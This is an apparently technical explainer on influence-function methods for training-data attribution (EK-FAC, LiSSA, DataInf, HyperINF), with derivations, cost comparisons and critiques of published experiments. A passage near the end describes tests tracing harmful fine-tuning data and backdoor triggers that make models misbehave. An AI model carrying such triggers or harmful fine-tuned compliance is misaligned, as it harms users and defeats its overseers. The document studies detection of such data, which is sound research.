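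$$A=\mathbb E\bigl[x\,x^\top\bigr],\qquad S=\mathbb E\bigl[\delta\,\delta^\top\bigr].$$

The output gradients $\delta$ are computed using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, which avoids the distortion that recorded labels can cause. If inputs and output gradients were statistically independent, $A$ and $S$ would determine the layer's whole curvature matrix, and applying its inverse to a gradient matrix $M$ would give $S^{-1}MA^{-1}$. For a 4096 by 4096 layer, $A$ and $S$ have about 17 million entries each, while the full curvature matrix has $2.8\times10^{14}$.

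Inputs and output gradients aren't independent, so EK-FAC adds a correction. For example, a layer might have one weight and two equally common tokens, one with $x^2=1$ and $\delta^2=9$, the other with $x^2=9$ and $\delta^2=1$. The weight's gradient is $x\delta$, so its true average square is 9, but multiplying the separate averages gives $5\times5=25$. EK-FAC takes only the directions from $A$ and $S$, by combining their eigenvectors, and measures the average squared gradient along each direction directly, which gives 9 here. It then adds the damping to each of these values and inverts each sum.

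To score a batch of queries, EK-FAC applies the inverse to the query gradients once. Full training gradients are too large to store, so it then recomputes each one to take the dot products. On GPT-2 small, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.394, the highest in the comparison, and stored only 2.1 GiB. Scoring the 487 queries took 20 hours, after 7 hours of preparation. The 20 hours may depend heavily on the implementation, since LoGRA's pass over the same training data took less than half an hour.

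### When to store and when to recompute

Building an index takes one gradient pass over the training data, while EK-FAC needs a new pass for every batch of queries. An index is therefore worth building when queries keep arriving for the same model and data. Choe and colleagues estimated that scoring 256 queries against their billion tokens with EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on an A100. They quote prices of about \$4 an hour for the GPU and \$0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage. At those prices, each EK-FAC batch would cost about \$45,000, while storing LoGRA's 3.5 TB index for a year would cost about \$920. At its measured speed, LoGRA would score the same queries in under two hours.

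Recomputation is better for a few important queries on a small or medium-sized dataset, where the extra accuracy justifies the wait. It also helps when disk space is short. Someone who knows all the queries in advance can use projected gradients without an index. This takes one pass over the training data to estimate the curvature and another to score each example and discard its gradient.

Each new version of the model requires a new index. Building one took about 70 hours on one H200 GPU for OLMo-3-7B, and between 180 and 200 hours on two for Apertus-70B. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's most accurate setting took four hours longer to prepare than LoGRA, but its faster queries make up for the extra time after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries. On Apertus-70B, making up the extra time takes about 295 batches.

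### Open questions at full scale

LoRIF has not been tested by retraining OLMo-3-7B or Apertus-70B. Li and colleagues defend the tail-patch score by showing that it rises almost in line with the LDS across gradient methods on GPT-2 small. This result supports using the tail-patch score to rank similar methods, but it doesn't show how well attribution scores would predict the behavior of a retrained 70-billion-parameter model. A method could also pick good top examples and still misjudge the combined effect of the millions ranked below them, which counts toward the LDS but not the tail-patch score.

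The large LoRIF tests also cover only fine-tuning data, so they can't trace an answer that relies on what the model learned in pretraining. TrackStar covered a full pretraining corpus, C4, but C4's 160 billion tokens are about 1% of the 15 trillion that Llama 3 trained on. A gradient pass over 15 trillion tokens would take at least 19 days on 1,000 H200 GPUs at the rate Li and colleagues measured for OLMo-3-7B.

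## How DataInf avoids inverting the curvature matrix

DataInf uses the full gradients and never builds the curvature matrix, whereas projected-gradient methods reduce the gradients to fewer dimensions so that the matrix is small enough to invert. Kwon and colleagues designed DataInf for models fine-tuned with LoRA, where each layer has relatively few trained parameters.

### The inverse that DataInf approximates

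DataInf approximates the damped influence function, which treats each layer separately and adds up the results:

$$\mathcal I(z_k)=-\sum_{l} v_l^\top\,(G_l+\lambda_l I)^{-1}\, g_{l,k},\qquad G_l=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}^\top .$$

Here $g_{l,k}$ is layer $l$'s part of the loss gradient for training example $k$, $v_l$ is the same part of the gradient for the query, and $\lambda_l$ is the layer's damping. When the query is a whole validation set, $v_l$ is the average gradient over that set. Helpful examples have negative scores.

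For a layer with $d$ trained parameters and $n$ training examples, building the curvature matrix takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations, and inverting it takes on the order of $d^3$. The rank-8 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 layer has $d=65{,}536$. With 1,000 training examples, building its matrix takes about 4 trillion operations and inverting it takes about 280 trillion. A large model has dozens of such layers.

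To compute the scores, we need only the vector $u=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$ for each layer, not the whole inverse, because the layer contributes $-u^\top g_k$ to the score of example $k$. We omit the layer index here for simplicity. LiSSA and DataInf both estimate $u$ directly.

### LiSSA and why it can diverge

LiSSA, short for "Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm", approaches $u$ in many small steps. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, introduced it as a way to train models, and Koh and Liang adapted it to influence functions. It uses the power series

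$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\cdots,$$

which holds for any number $a$ between 0 and 2. At $a=0.5$, for example, the terms 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to 2. The same series gives the inverse of a curvature matrix if all its eigenvalues are in this range. LiSSA starts from $r_0=v$ and adds one more term of the series in each step:

$$r_j=v+\bigl(I-(G+\lambda I)\bigr)\,r_{j-1}.$$

The product $Gr$ equals the average of $(g_i^\top r)\,g_i$ over the training examples, so computing it doesn't require building $G$. LiSSA also saves time by estimating this average from a random batch at each step.

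The series diverges if an eigenvalue is greater than 2. At $a=3$, its first five partial sums are 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, while the correct answer is 1/3. Multiplying $G+\lambda I$ by a small step size $\eta$ and correcting for this factor at the end fixes the problem. Koh and Liang tune the scaling until the series converges.

Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, show how to choose the step size $\eta$ without trial and error. LiSSA is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic function whose minimum is at $u$. The average estimate converges if $\eta$ is below $1/(s_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $s_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix. They estimated $s_{\max}$ at about 1,600 for the language model Llama-1 7B and 5,600 for Mistral 7B. With a step size of 1, the error would grow more than a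 thousandfold per step.

A small step size makes convergence slow, because in a direction with almost no curvature each step removes only a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining error. With damping of 5, Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 1,000 steps for Llama-1 7B and 2,000 for Mistral 7B, and smaller damping requires proportionally more steps. They also prove that LiSSA can diverge even at a suitable step size if the batches are too small, because a small batch can have much higher curvature than the full dataset. For the language models they measured, a batch of one sequence of ordinary length was large enough. They recommend LiSSA mainly as a baseline for checking methods that need less compute.

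The conjugate gradient method is an alternative that calculates a new step size at each step, so it doesn't need $s_{\max}$ in advance. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) applies it to LoRA parameters, using 20 training examples per step and a separate run for each validation example.

### Swapping the inverse and the average

DataInf replaces the iteration with a formula. The first step is to move the damping inside the average:

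$$G+\lambda I=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(g_i g_i^\top+\lambda I\bigr).$$

The exact method averages these matrices and then inverts the result. Kwon and colleagues invert each matrix first and then average the inverses:

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(g_i g_i^\top+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}.$$

The two sides generally differ, as a example with ordinary numbers shows. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, but the average of their inverses, 1 and 1/3, is about 0.67. For positive numbers, the average of the inverses is never smaller than the inverse of the average, and the same holds for these matrices in every direction. DataInf therefore never shrinks a direction more than the exact inverse would.

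The advantage of the swap is that each term is easy to invert. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix $A$ after the addition of an outer product:

$$(A+gg^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}gg^\top A^{-1}}{1+g^\top A^{-1}g}.$$

With $A=\lambda I$, this becomes

$$(gg^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\left(I-\frac{gg^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g\rVert^2}\right).$$

We can check the equation by applying both sides to $g$ and to vectors perpendicular to $g$. The matrix $gg^\top+\lambda I$ multiplies $g$ by $\lVert g\rVert^2+\lambda$, so its inverse must divide $g$ by that number, and the right-hand side does. The right-hand side also divides any vector perpendicular to $g$ by $\lambda$, as the inverse must.

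This step requires each example to contribute exactly one outer product, as it does when the curvature matrix uses the recorded labels. The full Gauss-Newton matrix doesn't generally have this form, so the inverses would take more computation.

Averaging the inverses and multiplying by the gradients gives DataInf's closed form:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{DataInf}}(z_k)=\sum_l\frac1{\lambda_l}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{v_l^\top g_{l,i}}{\lambda_l+\lVert g_{l,i}\rVert^2}\;g_{l,i}^\top g_{l,k}-v_l^\top g_{l,k}\right).$$

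The last term is the negative of the gradient dot product. The sum before it is a correction that depends on how the query and example $k$ each relate to the rest of the training data.

### Two passes over the training gradients

Evaluating the closed form directly requires the dot product of every pair of training gradients, which means a million dot products per layer for 1,000 examples. The algorithm avoids this by building one vector per layer for each query.

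1. In the first pass, compute $c_i=v^\top g_i/(\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2)$ for each training example and add $c_i g_i/n$ to a running total. Subtracting the total from $v$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the estimate

$$\hat u=\frac1\lambda\left(v-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,g_i\right).$$

2. In the second pass, compute $-\hat u^\top g_k$ for each training example and add up the results over the layers.

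The damping has to be known before the first pass. Kwon and colleagues base it on the average squared length of the gradients, so a program that doesn't store the gradients needs an extra pass to compute it. That pass doesn't depend on the query, so it only has to run once.

The estimate $\hat u$ can also be interpreted as a single step of an iterative method. The method starts at $v/\lambda$, which would be the exact answer if there were no curvature, and takes one gradient step on LiSSA's quadratic using the whole training set. If each example has its own step size, $1/(\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2)$, the result is exactly $\hat u$. DataInf takes only this one step, so it can't diverge, but it also has no later steps to correct the error.

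### Time and memory

Kwon and colleagues compare the costs for a network with $L$ layers of $d$ trained parameters each. The table also includes the faster version of LiSSA, which they describe in a footnote.

| Method | Order of operations | Order of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | $nd^2L+d^3L$ | $d^2$ |
| LiSSA with the full matrix | $nd^2L$ | $d^2$ |
| LiSSA with gradients only | $ndL$ | $d$ |
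| DataInf | $ndL$ | $d$ |

With 1,000 examples and 65,536 parameters in a layer, $nd$ is about 66 million, roughly four million times smaller than $d^3$. But the faster version of LiSSA, which Kwon and colleagues used in their experiments, needs the same order of computation as DataInf. DataInf's advantage over LiSSA is that it needs no repeated steps or step size. The table omits LiSSA's number of steps because it treats that number as a constant, though it can be in the thousands.

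The memory column covers only the working space for one layer. Storing the gradients of every training example takes $ndL$ numbers. Otherwise, the gradients must be recomputed in each pass.

Exact inversion also doesn't have to cost $d^3$. When there are fewer examples than parameters, the Woodbury identity gives the same $u$ from an $n$ by $n$ matrix. If $\Phi$ has the training gradients as rows, then

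$$u=\frac1\lambda\Bigl[v-\Phi^\top\bigl(n\lambda I+\Phi\Phi^\top\bigr)^{-1}\Phi v\Bigr].$$

The entries of $\Phi\Phi^\top$ are the dot products between training gradients. For 1,000 examples, computing them takes about 66 billion operations per layer, a thousand times as many as a DataInf pass but about four thousand times fewer than inverting the large matrix. Kwon and colleagues don't include this option in their comparison, though it would make exact scores practical for many small fine-tuning datasets.

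In the same formula, replacing $\Phi\Phi^\top$ with $n$ times its diagonal turns $u$ into $\hat u$, so DataInf uses the length of each training gradient but not the angles between gradients.

### An example with two gradients

Suppose a layer has two parameters, the two training examples have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and the damping is 1. The average outer product of the gradients has diagonal entries 0.5 and 4.5, and adding the damping gives 1.5 and 5.5. The exact inverse therefore has diagonal entries 0.667 and 0.182.

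DataInf inverts each example's damped curvature matrix separately, then averages the inverses. For two examples whose damped matrices have diagonals (2, 1) and (1, 10) and zeros elsewhere, the inverses have diagonals (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.1), which average to (0.75, 0.55). Averaging the matrices before inverting gives the exact result, about (0.67, 0.18). DataInf's first entry is therefore 12.5% too large, and its second is about three times the correct value.

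These errors can change the order of the scores. For a query with gradient $(1,1)$, the scores are as follows.

| Training gradient | Exact inverse | DataInf | Dot product, with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.667 | −0.75 | −1 |
| (0, 3) | −0.545 | −1.65 | −3 |

The first example is slightly more helpful by the exact formula. DataInf makes the second appear more than twice as helpful as the first, because it only slightly reduces the advantage the second example gets from its long gradient.

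LiSSA without scaling would diverge here because 5.5 is greater than 2. If each step used both examples and a step size of 1/5.5, LiSSA would need about 15 steps, starting from zero, to get both coordinates of $u$ within 1% of their exact values.

### When the swap is accurate

Each matrix $g_i g_i^\top+\lambda I$ is the damped curvature matrix of an imaginary training set that contains only copies of example $i$. DataInf averages the inverses from $n$ such training sets. If the real gradients are identical up to sign, these training sets all have the same curvature matrix as the real one, because $g$ and $-g$ have the same outer product. The average of the inverses then equals the inverse of the real damped curvature matrix.

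The opposite case is a set of $n$ mutually perpendicular gradients. Along the direction of $g_i$, the exact inverse and DataInf's estimate are

$$\frac{1}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2/n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1\lambda\left(1-\frac1n\cdot\frac{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right).$$

The exact inverse and DataInf's approximation both scale directions with no curvature by $1/\lambda$. Along a training gradient, the exact scaling factor approaches zero as the gradient gets longer, but with $n$ perpendicular gradients, DataInf's factor always stays above $(1-1/n)/\lambda$. With 1,000 such gradients, DataInf's factor is within 0.1% of $1/\lambda$ in every direction, so each layer's contribution is nearly proportional to the gradient dot product.

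If the perpendicular gradients all have the same length, the exact method divides every dot product by the same number, so both methods rank the examples almost identically. Their rankings can differ when the lengths vary, as in the two-gradient example. In *HyperINF*, Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025) found large errors for DataInf on random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

Real gradients fall between these extremes. Along any unit vector $v$, DataInf shrinks $1/\lambda$ by a fraction equal to the average of $(v\cdot g_i)^2/(\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2)$ over the training examples. For any set of perpendicular directions, these fractions add up to less than 1, so DataInf can remove nearly all of $1/\lambda$ along one direction or nearly half along each of two. The exact inverse can remove nearly all of it along as many directions as there are linearly independent training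 gradients.

### The damping rule

As a formula, Kwon and colleagues' damping rule, a tenth of the layer's average squared gradient entry, is

$$\lambda=\frac{0.1}{d}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert g_i\rVert^2 .$$

They don't discuss what this rule does to their formula, but we can work it out. At $d=65{,}536$, the damping is about 1.5 millionths of the average squared gradient length. It therefore barely affects $\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2$ unless an example's gradient is hundreds of times shorter than is typical. Ignoring it there gives

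$$\hat u\approx\frac1\lambda\left(I-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat g_i\,\hat g_i^\top\right)v,\qquad \hat g_i=\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

DataInf thus takes the query's gradient and subtracts roughly that gradient multiplied by the average outer product of unit-length training gradients. Training examples count equally in this correction regardless of the length of their gradients, which partly offsets the distortion from using recorded labels in the curvature matrix.

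Suppose every training gradient has a component along one shared direction, perhaps because all the prompts use the same template, and this component makes up half of each gradient's squared length. DataInf then halves the shared direction's contribution to the scores, while the exact inverse with the same damping removes nearly all of it.

Klochkov and Liu used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to compare 20 sentences, consisting of ten facts and a paraphrase of each. Comparing gradients directly generally made unrelated sentences look more similar than including the inverse curvature matrix did. They suggest this may be because directions with high curvature represent general features such as sentence structure, while those with low curvature represent more specific content. If so, a method that shrinks high-curvature directions too little would give too much weight to superficial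 similarity.

The damping also sets the relative weight of the layers. Each layer's contribution includes the factor $1/\lambda_l$, and $\lambda_l$ is proportional to the layer's average squared gradient entry. If typical gradient entries are ten times larger in one layer than in another of the same size, the first layer's dot products tend to be 100 times larger, but DataInf also divides them by a damping value 100 times larger. The plain dot product that Kwon and colleagues use for comparison doesn't include this factor, so some of DataInf's advantage over it could come from balancing the layers, even if the correction within each layer is small.

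LiSSA converges slowly with such light damping. The eigenvalues of $G$ add up to the average squared gradient length, and at most $n$ of them are above zero, so the largest is at least $10d/n$ times the damping. With 65,536 parameters and 1,000 examples, that ratio is at least 655. Even at the largest safe step size, the error in the flattest directions would take at least about 650 steps to fall by two-thirds. Kwon and colleagues ran LiSSA for 10 steps, which is probably too few for a fair test.

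### What the error bound establishes

Kwon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the two inverses, measured by the largest factor by which the difference can stretch a vector. If every gradient entry stays below some fixed size and the damping stays above some positive value, the difference is at most

$$\frac{2M^2d^2}{\lambda^3},$$

where the constant $M$ depends on the damping and the largest gradient entry.

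The proof expands each inverse around the inverse of the average matrix. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations from an average add up to zero. The remaining terms depend on the squared deviations, which are small if all the examples have similar outer products. The proof then bounds each deviation by the traces of the matrices. A trace is the sum of a matrix's $d$ diagonal entries, which are bounded, so it grows at most in proportion to $d$, and its square at most in proportion to $d^2$.

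This is Kwon and colleagues' theoretical argument for using DataInf with LoRA. A 4096 by 4096 layer has 256 times as many parameters as its rank-8 adapter. With the other constants unchanged, the adapter's bound is therefore 256², or 65,536, times lower.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so a smaller limit doesn't mean that the actual error is small, or even that it has fallen. In the two-gradient example, the traces give $M=9$, so the theorem limits the difference to at most 648, while the actual difference is 0.37. A simpler argument gives a limit of 1. Both inverses have eigenvalues between 0 and $1/\lambda$, and DataInf's is never the smaller one, so the difference can't exceed $1/\lambda$ for any number of parameters. The theorem's limit is always weaker, at least $8d^2/\lambda$, because the traces include the damping $d$ times.

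The growth with $d^2$ therefore comes from the method of proof and needn't appear in the error itself. For ten perpendicular gradients of equal length in a layer with ten parameters, with the damping set by Kwon and colleagues' rule, the difference between the inverses is 81% of $1/\lambda$. With 1,000 such gradients in a layer with 1,000 parameters, the $d^2$ in the theorem's bound is 10,000 times larger, but the difference rises only to 91% of $1/\lambda$.

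## How well DataInf works on LoRA fine-tuned models

DataInf's shortcut can be accurate or badly wrong depending on the lengths and angles of the training gradients, so only tests on real models can show how much the error matters. Kwon and colleagues ran three main experiments in 2023, all with LoRA. Other researchers have since tested DataInf at higher ranks and on other models, and got less favorable results.

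### Agreement with the exact formula

The first experiment compares DataInf's scores with those from the exact damped influence function. Kwon and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, because exact inversion would have taken too long on a much larger model. They fine-tuned it on four two-class tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, after flipping the labels of a random 20% of the training examples. They applied adapters of rank 1, 2 or 4 to the value matrices of the attention layers.

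On MRPC, a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, the Pearson correlation with the exact scores at rank 1 was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the gradient dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf also came closest to the exact scores on the other tasks and ranks, and when the labels were clean. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance in the exact scores that a straight-line fit explains, which is 41%, 25% and 20%. Even with the smallest adapter, DataInf therefore leaves more than half of that variance unexplained.

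DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Kwon and colleagues take this as support for their error bound, which grows with the number of parameters. The damping could also explain the drop. Their rule for setting it divides by the number of parameters, so raising the rank from 1 to 4 makes the damping four times smaller relative to the average squared gradient length. With lighter damping, the exact inverse shrinks high-curvature directions more strongly, and DataInf often doesn't match that shrinkage.

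This experiment compares DataInf with the exact formula, which is itself an approximation because it treats layers separately and builds its curvature matrix from recorded labels. Agreement between the two therefore doesn't show that DataInf predicts the effect of retraining.

### Finding mislabeled examples

The second experiment uses the same four tasks. Mislabeled examples should raise the validation loss and so score higher than clean ones. Kwon and colleagues measured how often a random mislabeled example scored higher than a random clean one. At rank 4, DataInf beat the dot product and LiSSA on all four tasks and was about as good as the exact formula, sometimes better.

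DataInf can outperform exact influence scores at finding flipped labels because this test doesn't measure how closely DataInf approximates those scores. Kwon and colleagues suggest that correctly labeled but ambiguous examples can also have a large exact influence, which would make flipped labels harder to identify from the exact scores.

Computing 4,500 scores on QQP, a duplicate-question task, took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 with LiSSA and 11,279 with exact inversion. The dot product was the fastest. The exact method's time probably depends heavily on the implementation, because building and inverting the rank-4 matrices for RoBERTa-large's 24 layers takes about 20 trillion operations, which a data-center GPU should finish in minutes rather than the three hours reported.

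In an appendix experiment, Kwon and colleagues kept the 70% of examples with the most helpful scores and retrained the model from scratch. DataInf's selection gave better accuracy than LiSSA's or the dot product's on most tasks, and it beat training on all the data on every task except MRPC. This is good evidence that DataInf can help clean a noisy dataset. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual scores, because only 20% of the examples had wrong labels, so at least a third of the 30% removed were correctly labeled.

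### Retrieving examples of the same class

The third experiment uses larger models, Llama-2-13B-chat for text and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for images. Each training set contains several classes, such as ten types of math problem, and the most helpful examples for a query are assumed to come from its own class. If that class has 90 training examples, recall is the share of the 90 top-ranked examples that belong to it.

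| Task | Training examples in the query's class | Recall by chance | Dot product | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 90 of 900 | 0.10 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Math problems, answer only | 90 of 900 | 0.10 | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Math problems with reasoning | 90 of 900 | 0.10 | 0.258 | 0.996 |
| Image style | 200 of 600 | 0.33 | 0.533 | 0.687 |
| Image subject | 3 of 93 | 0.03 | 0.210 | 0.315 |

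Kwon and colleagues left LiSSA out because it often failed to converge. When they rescaled the gradients to stabilize it, it gave the same results as the dot product.

DataInf's near-perfect results on text come from easy data. The math problems in each class share a template, such as a question about leftover pizza slices, and differ only in their numbers. A search for shared words would probably find problems from the same class too. The prompts for sentence transformations include a chatbot name that is unique to each class. The image subjects are harder because each has only three training images. DataInf finds about one of the three on average, which is still ten times better than chance.

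Retrieving examples from the right class also doesn't show that those examples taught the model to answer correctly. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B-chat solved only 20% of the answer-only math problems, up from 7%, so DataInf must have found the right template for many queries that the model got wrong.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that class membership and wrong labels are proxies for influence. None of the three main experiments removes the top-ranked examples, retrains the model and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

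### HyperINF: a more accurate inverse

Zhou and colleagues object to DataInf's swap because its error bound grows with the square of the number of parameters, although the actual error need not. Their alternative, HyperINF, computes the inverse of a matrix $A$ with Schulz's iteration. It starts from a rough guess $X_0$ and repeats

$$X_{t+1}=X_t\,(2I-AX_t).$$

The error $R_t=I-AX_t$ is zero when $X_t$ is the exact inverse of $A$, and substituting the update gives $R_{t+1}=R_t^2$. For example, if $A=4$ and the first guess is 0.1, the errors are 0.6, 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003, and the last guess is 0.2499. The method converges if every eigenvalue of $R_0$ is between −1 and 1, and starting from a small enough multiple of the identity matrix guarantees this.

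From that starting guess, Schulz's iteration adds up the same series as LiSSA with a fixed step size and the full training set, but it doubles the number of terms with each iteration. Twenty iterations therefore add up about as many terms as a million LiSSA steps. However, each iteration multiplies whole matrices, while LiSSA only multiplies vectors.

HyperINF also uses a smaller curvature matrix. An adapter matrix with $d$ rows and $r$ columns has $dr$ parameters, so its ordinary curvature matrix has $d^2r^2$ entries. HyperINF keeps each gradient $g_i$ in its $d$ by $r$ shape and uses the average of $g_i g_i^\top$, which has $d^2$ entries. At rank 16, this takes 1/256 of the memory. The derivation assumes that the columns of the gradient are independent, have the same distribution and have mean zero, an assumption Zhou and colleagues call idealized. In their comparison at rank 8, using the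 smaller matrix worked about as well for finding mislabeled examples as using the full one.

In the test on random vectors, DataInf had large errors, HyperINF reached a low error in every setting, and LiSSA usually diverged. Zhou and colleagues used 200 to 12,800 vectors with 512 to 4,096 dimensions and damping of 0.01. DataInf's errors can matter less for ranking examples than their size suggests. With 12,800 vectors in 512 dimensions, the average outer product is close to the identity matrix, so the exact inverse multiplies vectors by roughly 1, while DataInf multiplies them by almost 100. Making every score 100 times larger doesn't change their order.

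The results on fine-tuned models are more informative. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of flipped labels found by inspecting the most suspicious 20% or 40% of the data, averaged over six GLUE tasks. The other rows give average accuracy on four tasks after training on the selected data.

| Experiment | Random | Dot product | DataInf | HyperINF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, RoBERTa-large, rank 16, top 20% | 20 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 57.7 |
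| Flipped labels, RoBERTa-large, rank 16, top 40% | 40 | 57.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Data selection, Llama-2-7B, rank 64, best 5% | 45.4 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Data selection, Llama-2-7B, rank 64, best 20% | 46.1 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| Data selection, vision-language model, best 5% | 51.6 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Data selection, vision-language model, best 20% | 57.3 | 58.0 | 57.4 | 59.6 |

At rank 16, DataInf is only two to three points better than the dot product at finding flipped labels. HyperINF beats DataInf on every task except SST-2, which tests sentiment classification of sentences. In data selection, the two methods differ by at most about two points, and the results have no error bars, so these results are weak evidence for either method.

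HyperINF's advantage may come partly from its different curvature matrix, not only from its more accurate inverse. Kwon and colleagues found that inverting DataInf's matrix exactly didn't clearly improve the detection of mislabeled examples at rank 4. Accuracy may matter more at higher ranks, or HyperINF's matrix may suit the task better.

### Retraining without groups of examples

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small test closer to the question attribution is meant to answer. For each method, they sorted the training examples by score, split them into five equal groups and retrained RoBERTa-large without each group in turn. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the groups' average scores and the changes in validation loss.

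| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | HyperINF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | −0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| MRPC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| QNLI | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| QQP | −0.30 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| RTE | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.90 | 0.70 |

DataInf's average correlation across the six tasks is 0.02, no better than random scores would get, while HyperINF's is 0.57. Each correlation is very noisy because it covers only five groups. For random orderings, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a single task and about 0.2 on the average of six. HyperINF's average is therefore unlikely to be luck, but DataInf's true average could still be moderately positive.

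The −0.90 on SST-2 is especially odd, because DataInf found 75% of the flipped labels there by inspecting 20% of the data. If both experiments used the same corrupted data, removing the worst-scored group should have helped the model a lot.

### What HyperINF costs

For each adapter matrix, DataInf needs working memory for $dr$ numbers, and HyperINF needs it for $d^2$. For a 4096 by 8 matrix, that is 32,768 numbers for DataInf and 16.8 million (67 megabytes at four bytes each) for HyperINF. HyperINF does two matrix multiplications per iteration, so the 25 iterations that Zhou and colleagues used take about 3.4 trillion multiplications of individual numbers. DataInf's passes over 1,000 examples take on the order of 100 million.

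In practice, the difference in speed depends on the hardware. On a CPU, HyperINF was the slowest method and DataInf the fastest. On an A100 GPU, which handles large matrix multiplications efficiently, HyperINF was slightly faster than DataInf, and LiSSA took about four times as long. These timings are for RoBERTa-large, where $d$ is 1,024. A model four times as wide would need 64 times as much computation for each inverse, so HyperINF may not remain the fastest on the GPU for larger models.

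### Failures on 7-billion-parameter models

Much of the criticism of DataInf applies to influence functions in general. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested DataInf, LiSSA and the dot product on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both fine-tuned with LoRA. It also tested RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their internal representations in the model are to the query's.

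One task was to find harmful training examples. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on a mixture of harmful and benign examples raised the rate at which it complied with harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%. Fine-tuning on benign examples alone raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the increase. For a query about insider trading, however, DataInf ranked a benign example about recycling paper highest.

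The other tasks were to match each query with training examples of the same class, or with examples containing the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. The table gives the percentage of queries whose top-ranked example was of the expected kind, with results for Llama-2-7B listed before those for Mistral-7B.

| Task | Dot product | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1 / 21.2 | 7.3 / 10.0 | 97.7 / 96.0 |
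| Emotions | 26.7 / 43.8 | 33.2 / 35.5 | 88.5 / 92.2 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 / 54.0 | 39.0 / 32.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Math problems | 98.0 / 94.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Backdoors, one trigger | 72.0 / 82.0 | 73.0 / 79.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Backdoors, five triggers | 42.6 / 20.0 | 26.0 / 16.3 | 100 / 95.7 |

With 20 harmful examples out of 250, random guessing would be right 8% of the time, so DataInf does no better than chance on Llama-2-7B. It usually does better than the dot product on Llama-2-7B and worse on Mistral-7B.

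The math results also conflict with those of Kwon and colleagues, who made the dataset. On Llama-2-7B, 85.1% of the dot product's top-ranked examples and 85.2% of DataInf's came from the query's class. In the original experiment on Llama-2-13B-chat, the dot product's recall was 0.258. DataInf's large advantage on math problems therefore seems to depend on the model or the implementation.

RepSim's success also warrants some caution, because tests that count examples of the same kind favor a method based on similarity. On Mistral-7B, RepSim nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but only 16% of its top 20 examples were harmful. Li, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections gave the best accuracy on emotions and sentence transformations, and all the methods did about equally well on math. This shows that RepSim's examples are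 useful for training, but not that its scores predict the effect of removing them.

### The proposed causes of failure

Li, Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is error in the inverse. They argue that a LoRA model's curvature matrix has low rank, so its damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$ and influence functions reduce to the dot product. This is true in directions that no training gradient covers, but the scores depend on the covered directions. If the curvature in a covered direction is 10 and the damping is 0.1, the exact inverse is about 0.1, while $1/\lambda$ is 10. The argument applies better to DataInf, which can come close to the dot product, than to the exact formula.

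The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not reach a stable optimum. The accuracy of DataInf and the dot product rose and fell together during training, while RepSim stayed accurate. This fits the idea that unreliable gradients make both methods less accurate, which a better inverse wouldn't fix.

The third is that changes in parameters don't reliably track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on benign or on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data made it unsafe. But influence functions also use the direction of a change, through the query's gradient. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about as far as if their parameters had moved in perpendicular directions. An influence function could therefore still distinguish the two changes, even though they were the same size.

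### Choosing layers and combining their scores

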